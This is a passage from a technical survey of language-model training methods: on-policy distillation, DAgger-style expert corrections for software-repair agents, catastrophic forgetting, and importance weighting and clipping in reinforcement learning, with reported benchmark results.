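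Thinking Machines built this by changing one line of an existing reinforcement learning program. The program samples answers from the student, gets the teacher's log probabilities in a single pass, and uses $A_t$ as the reward for each token. It doesn't need finished answers, because every token has its own score. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't show where the mistake was.

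On-policy distillation can take much less computation than reinforcement learning or further fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. The Qwen3 team started from a student that scored 55.0% on AIME'24 after training on teacher-written answers. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a student's score on the same benchmark from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than fine-tuning on more of the teacher's answers. The higher figure includes the computation needed to generate those answers.

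The method has stricter requirements than DAgger. It needs the teacher's token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold, though a closed model can still write corrections or critiques of the student's work. The student must also sometimes produce good tokens, because only the tokens it samples are scored. Thinking Machines therefore first fine-tunes the student on teacher-written text, so that it sometimes samples the relevant tokens.

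The teacher's scores can also be poor guides in states that only a weak student would reach. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives low probabilities to the phrases that start the wrong line of reasoning, but it doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the preceding text. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) argues for this reason that a teacher that can solve problems from scratch can't necessarily guide a student out of a flawed attempt.

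*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two further conditions for success. The teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student's training didn't already cover, so a higher benchmark score is not enough. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, likewise organise the field around when a teacher's guidance stays reliable as the student changes.

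### How closely to follow the student

Li and colleagues compared several of these methods on software repair. Their students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The scores are the percentages of 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified that each student solved:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
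| Successful teacher trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, with a random choice of who acts at each turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger did best, and its advantage over on-policy distillation was largest early in training. After 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 20% of a 100-problem subset with DAgger and 13% with on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues attribute this to the student's early runs soon reaching dead ends, where even a good teacher can give little help. In DAgger, the teacher's turns keep the run productive.

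Li and colleagues also tracked the divergence from the 4B student to the teacher on the student's own states. When the student trained only on teacher trajectories, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. A rise like this while the loss on demonstrations is still falling suggests that the student is matching the teacher better on the teacher's states but worse on its own.

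Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, explain part of the difference between DAgger and on-policy distillation. The earlier turns and the text so far in the current turn are both part of a language model's state, and either can come from the student or the teacher. Gao and colleagues trained models on all four combinations, always with the teacher's token probabilities as the target. The teacher was a frozen copy of the untrained student with written advice about the task in its prompt. An 8B model's success rates on WebShop, a simulated online shop, were:

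| Earlier turns | Current turn so far | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 58.9% |

Across three models and four environments, combining the student's history with the teacher's current turn, as DAgger does, gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 cases. Using the student's text for both, as in ordinary on-policy distillation, gave the lowest success rate in all 12.

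The student's history helps because it contains mistakes to correct. More than 80% of the student's histories contained an earlier uncorrected error, compared with fewer than 20% of the teacher's. But the teacher handles these mistakes better when it writes the whole turn itself. The 8B teacher responded appropriately to such a history 80.2% of the time when it started from a blank turn, but only 56.2% of the time when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command.

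Data that was weak by itself still helped in a mixture. For a 14B model, equal parts of all four combinations beat the best single one by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and leaving out the fully student-generated part made the mixture worse. Using most of the teacher's text early in training and most of the student's text late also helped. Gao and colleagues tested only teachers and students of the same size, so a much stronger teacher might change the ranking.

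### Handing over to the expert mid-run

Lauffer and colleagues' method, which they call on-policy expert corrections, is a simpler relative of DAgger. The motivation was the growing gap they had measured between the students' histories and the expert's. For each turn, they took groups of ten runs, fitted a normal distribution to each group's 4,096-dimensional history vectors, and compared the student's groups with the expert's using the Fréchet distance:

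$$\|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $m$ is a group's mean vector and $C$ is its covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread around the mean. Ten runs are far too few to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions, so the absolute distances mean little. The comparison is still informative, because the distance between groups of expert runs stayed very low, while the distance from the students to the expert rose in later turns. Some of that rise may come from easy runs ending early and leaving only the difficult ones.

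To collect corrections, Lauffer and colleagues switched from the student to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. They used software to rewrite the history in the expert's usual format and did not tell the expert that another model had written the earlier turns. The expert then worked until it submitted a patch. They discarded failed repairs and runs where the student submitted before the switch.

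In one example, yamllint, a program that checks configuration files, rejects a list of files to ignore. The student spends 29 turns reading the same few source files in small pieces, then starts again from the top. The expert then takes over, finishes reading one file and finds two places where the code accepts only a single string. It writes a script to reproduce the bug, fixes the code and runs the test suite.

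DAgger can't use the tests in this way. It asks the expert for an action at every state but often executes the student's action instead, so the tests can't show whether the expert's actions would have led to a working patch. Handing over completely to the expert does provide that evidence, but the method then loses DAgger's guarantee because the expert's own actions lead to many of the states in the data.

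The student in the larger experiment had already trained on 2,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified after further training were:

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 mixed and 961 expert | 39.0% |
| 961 mixed and 2,000 expert | 40.0% |
| Corrections without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
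| Corrections with the student's turns in the loss | 31.8% |

The fairest comparison is between 36.0% and 40.0%, because both students trained on about 3,000 further trajectories. The difference is 20 problems out of 500, which could be chance in a single comparison. But the mixed data also gave a score 4.6 points higher at about 2,000 trajectories, and it gave better results than pure expert data for the 7B student. Li and colleagues' similar method, in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, also gave better results than teacher trajectories at both model sizes.

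The evidence on when to switch is weaker. Lauffer and colleagues trained three students on 744 trajectories each, with switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30. The students scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, respectively. The researchers conclude that later switches help more, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight problems. None of the students improved much on the original 31.2%, perhaps because 744 trajectories were too few.

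The repetition filter removes trajectories in which the student takes an identical action three times in a row or issues at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. It removed only 3.63% of the 32B student's data, but leaving those trajectories in lowered the student's score by 3.6 points. Looping trajectories are long, so each carries more weight in training than a typical one. If 4 of 100 trajectories loop and are four times as long as the others, they make up 14% of all turns. The filter made a larger difference for the smaller student, which solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite without it and 17% with it, compared with 13.3% before training.

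### Why the student's own successes lowered its score

Lauffer and colleagues also tried data that the student generated from start to finish. The 32B student made three passes over the training problems and fixed the bug in 36% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the first batch of runs that the expert finished. The researchers kept the successful runs and applied the repetition filter. Training on these trajectories severely lowered the 32B student's score and gave the 7B student little or no improvement.

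This may seem odd, since every trajectory ended in a working patch. But consider what the filter does. If $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successful trajectories follow the distribution

$$q(\tau) = \frac{\pi(\tau)R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}\pi(\tau')R(\tau')}.$$

Filtering for success doesn't change the relative probability of any two successful trajectories. If the student is five times as likely to produce a successful fix with a muddled search as with a direct one, successful fixes with muddled searches will also be five times as likely in the training data. The tests check only the patch, so every pointless command in a successful trajectory becomes a training target.

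The model scored 31.8% when the loss included the student's turns, which supports this explanation because those trajectories also ended in working patches. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify why patches failed. It attributed 47.0% of the wrong patches this student submitted to not following instructions, compared with 24.2% when the loss covered only the expert's turns and 40.8% before any of this training.

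Repeated training on a fixed set of samples is another likely cause. If the student trained on its own unfiltered output, the expected change would at first be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right] = 0.$$

When a student trains on its own filtered samples, anything it learns comes from the filter or from chance variation in the samples. Lauffer and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes over the same data), which gives the student time to fit that chance variation. The data also over-represents problems that the student could already solve. The experiments don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

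### On-policy data and forgetting

Other experiments support using on-policy data, mostly because it protects the model's existing abilities. Fine-tuning on a new task often damages these abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. Some copies of each model learned by reinforcement learning from their own attempts, and others by supervised fine-tuning on correct demonstrations from outside sources. At similar accuracy on the new task, the copies that learned from their own attempts kept much more of their earlier ability.

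To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task in which a small network labels images of digits. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of an even digit, and likewise for odd ones, so there are many ways to be fully correct. The network had also learned to classify clothes, and its accuracy on those showed how much it forgot. Across training methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against

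$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\pi$ the fine-tuned one, and $x$ an input from the new task. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The best measure of how much the network's weights had changed reached only 0.58. For the language models, the fit with KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71. An engineer can compute this divergence without any data from the old tasks.

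A correlation doesn't show that the divergence matters in itself, so Shenfeld and colleagues constructed "oracle" labels that are always correct and as close as possible to the base model. If the base model is shown a 4 and gives a probability of 0.4 to "4", 0.1 to "0" and 0.5 to odd digits, the oracle removes the odd digits and scales the rest up proportionally, to 0.8 for "4" and 0.2 for "0". One of the ordinary fine-tuning sets labelled every even digit "0". Both sets of labels are fully correct, but the divergence from the labels to the base model is 0.69 for the oracle and 2.30 for the all-zero labels.

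The network trained on oracle labels forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore avoid heavy forgetting, even on data the policy didn't generate, but the labels have to be close to what the model would have done anyway. Nobody can compute oracle labels for long texts, but keeping a model's own correct answers approximates them, because the filtered distribution $q$ is the closest one to the current policy that always succeeds. In the science task, supervised training on a steady supply of fresh correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. An offline method that also learned from wrong answers forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

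Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. For example, they trained an 8B Llama model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Supervised training on a 70B model's answers raised its accuracy on the game by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the game by 60.4 points without reducing performance on the other tasks.

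Chen and colleagues then varied how often the model generated new data. In one version, it answered every prompt five times before training, and they kept the correct answers. This didn't prevent forgetting. When a 1.5B Qwen model trained this way on general-knowledge questions, its average on other tasks fell by 14.0 points, compared with 11.9 when it trained on the 70B model's answers and 0.5 with reinforcement learning. In another version, the model generated new answers at the start of every epoch. Its accuracy on the new task was then about the same as with the 70B model's answers, or higher, with little or no forgetting. They tested this on two Qwen models and two tasks.

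KL divergence is a less reliable predictor of forgetting outside the toy task. Training the 1.5B model on its own answers moved it less far from its starting point than training it on the 70B model's answers (a divergence of 3.0 against 9.2), yet caused more forgetting. Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting (an $R^2$ of about 0.27 for a linear fit). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and an often negative one on another, with only six runs for each combination of model and task. A large divergence is still a reason to test whether a model has kept its old abilities, but it may have lost some even when the divergence is small.

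Two theoretical results help explain why correct labels can do damage. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and shows that fitting the style of correct demonstrations can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) considers a teacher that scores the student's own samples. A teacher that changes the relative probabilities of equally successful answers adds divergence that the task didn't require. If divergence predicts forgetting, such a teacher causes extra forgetting even though the data is on-policy.

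### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lauffer and colleagues measured how well the student repaired software after training on that task, but not whether it had become worse at anything else. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mainly studied abilities other than the one being trained. The results don't directly contradict each other, because a model could keep all its old skills and still be no better at fixing bugs.

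The training procedures also differed. Lauffer and colleagues' student generated its own data once, before training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, data generated this way caused heavy forgetting, and the good results came from data that the model kept refreshing. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their mixed trajectories, whose student turns become off-policy as training goes on, and suggest collecting them over several rounds.

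Stale data can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues' models got better at the new task even when they generated their data only once. The quality of the samples probably matters too. Chen and colleagues' models wrote a single answer to a short question, so checking the answer covers much of what the model did. A software repair can take 80 turns, all judged by one test result. Lauffer and colleagues' student had already learned from Claude's trajectories, so its own attempts were probably worse examples than those.

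Fresh data may prevent the damage without raising scores much. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the reinforcement learning runs used new attempts throughout but raised the two students' scores by only 0.4 and 0.5 points. The comparison is uneven because those runs had 293 training problems, while the other methods had 2,338. But a student that solves 8% of problems produces few successes to learn from, and an expert can demonstrate repairs that the student would almost never find.

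An engineer can also use expert data for the new task and the model's own data to protect old tasks. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the base model generates text resembling its earlier training data, and the new model trains on this text alongside the new task's data. On average, this lowers the divergence from the base model to the new one on the old material, and it eliminated forgetting in the experiments. Similarly, when Thinking Machines taught Qwen3-8B the contents of the company's internal documents, it mixed in ordinary chat prompts with answers that Qwen3-8B had written before the training. These answers preserved the model's chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

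## Reweighting data when the probabilities are known

Fresh data is expensive, so most training reuses data from an expert, an older policy or a different setting. Importance weighting is meant to correct for the difference between this data and what the policy encounters in use, without collecting new data. It multiplies each example's loss by the density ratio, which is the example's probability density in use divided by its density in the training data, so that examples count in proportion to how common they are in use.

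### The importance-weighting identity

Kimura and Hino derive the correction for continuous inputs. With discrete inputs it takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right] &= \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\\
&= \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{use}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\ell(x,y)].
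\end{aligned}$$

The car drifts 1% of the time when the expert drives and 10% when the policy drives. Suppose the policy chooses the wrong action in 30% of drifting states and 1% of centred ones. Its average error is then 1.3% on the expert's states and 3.9% on its own. Weighting the expert's drifting states by 10 and the centred ones by 0.91 raises the first average to 3.9%.

The cancellation works only if every input that occurs in use is in the support of the training distribution. The weights must also be correct. For example, a weight of 5 instead of 10 would give an error of 2.4%. Both lines use the same $p(y\mid x)$, so the labels must be right for use as well as for training. A bad label on a drifting state counts ten times as much after weighting.

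In imitation, the weights also need updating after every round of training, because the policy's states change.

### When weights change what a model learns

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that, with enough data, the density ratio is the best weight if no setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution, and equal weights are best if some setting does.

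Fitting a straight line to the curve $y=x^2$ shows how weights can change the best fit. The best line has a slope of 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. No line can match the whole curve, so the weights determine where it fits well. A quadratic model can match the curve everywhere, so weights don't change its ideal solution and only make the noise in some examples count for more.

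In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extend the second half of this result to limited data. They prove that the unweighted method's extra loss in use shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor. This holds even if the density ratio is unbounded. If the model can't match the truth but the ratio is bounded, the weighted method is optimal in certain worst cases. The proofs cover models with a fixed number of parameters and, in their basic form, assume that the loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of deep networks.

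In Spencer and colleagues' terms, weighting therefore has little to offer in the easy regime but can help in the Goldilocks regime.

Deep networks often fit their training data perfectly, and the weights can then lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with relative weights on the two classes from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weightings had no visible effect. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases.

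The cause is the shape of the loss. Let $z$ be the margin, which measures how confidently the network gets a training example right. For large margins the usual cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ only shifts the margin:

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 is equivalent to shifting the margin by 5.5, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all once training has pushed them to 500. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so limits the margins, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

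Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced the exponential tail with $1/z^\alpha$. A weight then rescales the margin by a fixed factor, however large the margin gets:

$$\frac{w}{z^\alpha} = \frac{1}{(z/w^{1/\alpha})^\alpha}.$$

This raised test accuracy by up to 9 points over weighted cross-entropy. But the weights that worked in the theoretical analysis were roughly the cube of the standard ratio, so the identity no longer explains why the method succeeds.

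Most of this evidence concerns weights on classes. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found the same fading but little difference between its set-ups for covariate shift, perhaps because the datasets were unsuitable. The fading should be weaker for language models, because they usually train for only a few epochs and their loss can't reach zero when the same text can continue in several ways.

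### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose 99 examples have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50.5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 2,575, so the effective sample size is $10{,}000/2{,}575\approx 3.9$. A single example supplies just over half the total weight. The weights in the driving example are much less uneven, and 1,000 expert states, 10 of them drifting, have an effective sample size of 550.

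A high effective sample size doesn't prove that the data is adequate. If an engineer samples 100 of the expert's states independently, there is a 37% chance that none of them is drifting. All the weights are then 0.91 and the effective sample size is 100, although the sample contains no information about drifting. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates were consistently below the true error. Samples that miss rare but heavily weighted mistakes would produce this pattern.

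Several adjustments make the weights less extreme at the cost of some bias. One raises the ratio $r$ to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Another uses the relative weight

$$\frac{r}{(1-\lambda)+\lambda r},$$

which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, a ratio of 10 becomes 3.2 under the first method and 1.8 under the second.

Self-normalising divides every weight by the average weight in the sample, which cancels any constant factor by which all the weights are wrong. It introduces a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. But it leaves the effective sample size unchanged, so the example with a weight of 50.5 would still dominate.

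### Text with recorded probabilities

For camera images, the probabilities in the density ratio are unknown, so an engineer has to estimate the ratio from samples. For text that a language model generated itself, the engineer can calculate the ratio. The model computes a probability for each token it samples, and the software can store that probability. Running the current policy over the same text gives the other probability in the ratio.

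Reweighting is most useful in reinforcement learning. The policy answers each prompt several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. An answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, often divided by the standard deviation. To save time, engineers usually split one large batch of answers across several updates. After the first update, the remaining answers come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

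The exact weight for a whole response of $T$ tokens is the product of the token ratios:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The probabilities of tool outputs cancel, because the same command gives the same distribution of outputs whichever policy wrote it.

Products of this kind quickly become extreme. If every token is 5% more likely under the current policy, a 200-token response has a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If every token is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. Ratios that vary in both directions also reduce the effective sample size. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective sample size is about 61% of the number of responses at 200 tokens and 0.7% at 2,000.

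Most methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio $w_t$. This corrects for changes in how the policy chooses the next token, but not for changes in how often it reaches the text before that token. For example, suppose the old policy opened the wrong file in half of its software repairs and the current policy does so in 10%. The tokens written after opening the wrong file should have an extra factor of 0.2 in their weights, and those written after opening the right file should have an extra factor of 1.8. Per-token weighting omits these factors, so half of the later training data still comes from repairs in which the policy opened the wrong file. This is covariate shift, with the text so far as the input.

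*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise that multiplies the ratios up to the current token and ignores the later ones. It describes the resulting estimate as unbiased, with lower variance than the full product gives. The cumulative ratio corrects the distribution of states, but if the only reward comes at the end, that reward still reflects how the old policy finished the response.

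### Clipping, truncation, averaging and acceptance tests

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, tested several ways of controlling the weights by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

| Method | Weight | Bias | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | Ignores the shift | Low | 47.3 |
| Token ratio | $w_t$ | Leaves the shift in states | Rare large weights | 48.1 |
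| Clipping (GRPO) | $w_t$, or 0 past a limit | Also drops some tokens | Lower | 49.1 |
| Truncation (CISPO) | $\min(w_t, C)$ | Also underweights tokens that have become much likelier | Bounded weights | 54.4 |
| Sequence average (GSPO) | $W^{1/T}$, or 0 past a limit | Corrects long responses too little | Low | 52.4 |
| Selective Importance Sampling, with GRPO | 1 if accepted, otherwise as in GRPO | Pulls weights towards 1 | Lower | 52.6 |
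| Sequence ratio | $W$ | None | Can grow exponentially with length | Not tested |
| Self-normalised sequence ratio | $W$ divided by its average | Shrinks with more responses | Still dominated by the largest weights | Not tested |

Clipping comes from an older algorithm called PPO. It replaces $w_tA$ in the objective with

$$\min\big(w_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

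With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a bad answer stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping therefore limits further movement in a direction the policy has already taken. It does not cap every large weight, because a token in a bad answer with a ratio of 5 still contributes with a weight of 5.

Truncation caps the importance weight but keeps the token's gradient. In this comparison, it scored 5.3 points higher than GRPO's clipping, which suggests that the tokens that clipping dropped were useful. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also criticizes dropping tokens and proposes a training method that avoids importance weights.

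#### Averaging over the sequence

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, which gives every token in a response the same weight:

$$W^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log w_t\right).$$

One argument for weighting whole responses instead of tokens is that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the weight should as well. Another is that a token ratio can't correct a distribution because the data contains only one token sampled from each state. This second argument is weak, because an importance-weighted estimate is unbiased even with a single sample, and the averaging takes place over the whole batch. Sequence ratios also have the same difficulty, since a long response is rarely sampled more than once.

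The exponent $1/T$ also has a drawback. If every token is 5% more likely, GSPO's weight is 1.05 at any length, whereas the exact weight is about 1.6 for 10 tokens and about 17,000 for 200. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that the correction therefore gets weaker as responses get longer.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more efficiently than GRPO. Its clipping limits were 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above 1, and it dropped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. With limits this narrow, most of the remaining weights are probably very close to 1. If so, GSPO does little to correct for the shift and mainly filters out responses whose probability has already changed in the desired direction.

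GSPO helps most clearly with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. After one update to the Qwen3 model, about 10% of the sub-networks it used for the same response had changed. Individual token ratios therefore fluctuated sharply, while the average over a response stayed stable. GRPO needed an extra procedure that replayed the old choice of sub-networks, and GSPO did not.

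#### Accepting or rejecting tokens

Selective Importance Sampling adapts rejection sampling, a standard way of turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. In each state, it finds the largest ratio $M$ among the old policy's most probable tokens, usually the top ten, and accepts the sampled token with probability $w_t/M$. Except for tokens outside the top ten, accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution. Li, Li and colleagues therefore give accepted tokens a weight of 1 and leave rejected tokens with their ordinary ratio. They say this introduces no bias.

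That would be true if they discarded the rejected tokens. Because they keep them, a token with ratio $w$ has an average weight of

$$\frac{w}{M}\cdot 1+\left(1-\frac{w}{M}\right)w = w+\frac{w(1-w)}{M},$$

which is closer to 1 than it should be. Suppose the old policy chooses equally between two tokens, and the current policy chooses the first 75% of the time. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. The first token always passes and has a weight of 1, while the second has an average weight of 0.67. The first token then makes up 60% of the weighted data, compared with 50% for no correction and 75% for the exact ratio.

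Li, Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the token-level and sequence-level gradients, which grows with

$$D=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\log w_t|.$$

They argue that the method tightens this bound by setting many of the ratios to 1. By that logic, a response whose tokens all passed the test would have no error, even if its true sequence ratio were 17,000.

The method still improved the average score in every pairing of algorithm and model tested. With GRPO, it added 3.5 points on mathematics for the 8B model and 6.4 for a 30B mixture-of-experts model. With GSPO, it added 1.1 and 3.0, respectively. It also helped when each batch was used for 16 updates, although accuracy fell with more reuse, with or without the method.

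The gains may come from keeping tokens that clipping would drop. A token whose probability has risen sharply is the most likely to pass the test, and a weight of 1 puts it back inside the clipping limits. Truncation, which also keeps such tokens, scored 54.4. The best version of Selective Importance Sampling, with the looser clipping limits of a method called DAPO, scored 55.1.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

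Data can be off-policy even before the first update. Most large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they have the same parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding difference can send a token through a different sub-network and change its probability considerably.

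Before correcting the mismatch, an engineer has to make sure that the recorded probabilities are the ones the sampler used. Some samplers restrict the choice to the most probable tokens but report probabilities from before the restriction, which gives the ratio the wrong denominator. The restriction also removes tokens from the support, and no weight can restore them. Converting the text back into tokens can cause another error, because the same text can split into different tokens from the ones that were sampled.

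Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why a fixed cap on the ratio treats tokens unevenly. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for a token and $q$ the sampler's. The ratio is

$$\frac{p}{q} = p+(1-p)e^{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. If $e^\epsilon=3$, the ratio is 2.8 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. A fixed cap therefore acts mostly on tokens the model was unsure about, although the disagreement is the same size. Yu and colleagues instead cap the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which is stricter for confident tokens. Their default for $\lambda$ is 2.3.

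They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and averaged the scores on five benchmarks over three runs:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Zero weight outside a fixed range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
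| More precise number format (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but a badly chosen cap can do far more harm than no correction. On Qwen1.5-MoE, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced the average from 31.4 to 8.9. The lower cap affected about the same share of tokens as the confidence-dependent one, so the damage came from which tokens it affected. Raising unusually small weights gave an even lower average, 6.0. In the trained model, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance, so raising the small ones adds bias and barely reduces the variance.

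*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that capping weights or setting some to zero sometimes only delays a collapse in training. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They split the mismatch into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{q} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{q}.$$

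Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the trainer computes with the sampler's older parameters. The first term measures how far the policy has moved since the sampler last received new parameters, and the second measures the numerical difference between the programs. In the experiments, the numerical difference stayed roughly constant, while the effect of old parameters grew with each update. Any error the correction left moved the policy further from the sampler, which made the next error larger.

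They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with Countdown, the arithmetic game. One sampler used low-precision 8-bit numbers, and the other kept its initial parameters for all 40 training steps. On-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy:

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated token ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated ratio and centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

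Centring subtracts the average gradient of the log probability at each position. This average is zero when the policy samples its own tokens, but not when another distribution supplies them, in which case it pushes the policy in some direction even if all tokens have equal advantages. Centring was enough for the 8-bit sampler, but the growing gap between the current policy and the old parameters used for sampling also required ratios.

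When the sampler used old parameters, clipping failed if the ratio compared the current policy with the trainer's policy at the start of each batch. Accuracy fell to 0% because that ratio leaves out all the changes to the policy since the sampler's last update. The denominator has to be the text's probability under the policy that generated it.

For a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half of the batch at step 11, just as training with truncated ratios began to depart from on-policy training. By step 30, the distance between the resulting models was 152 times the usual distance between two on-policy runs. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore copy the current parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size drops below half of the batch. This prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. The threshold comes from short runs on small models,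 so other systems may need a different one.

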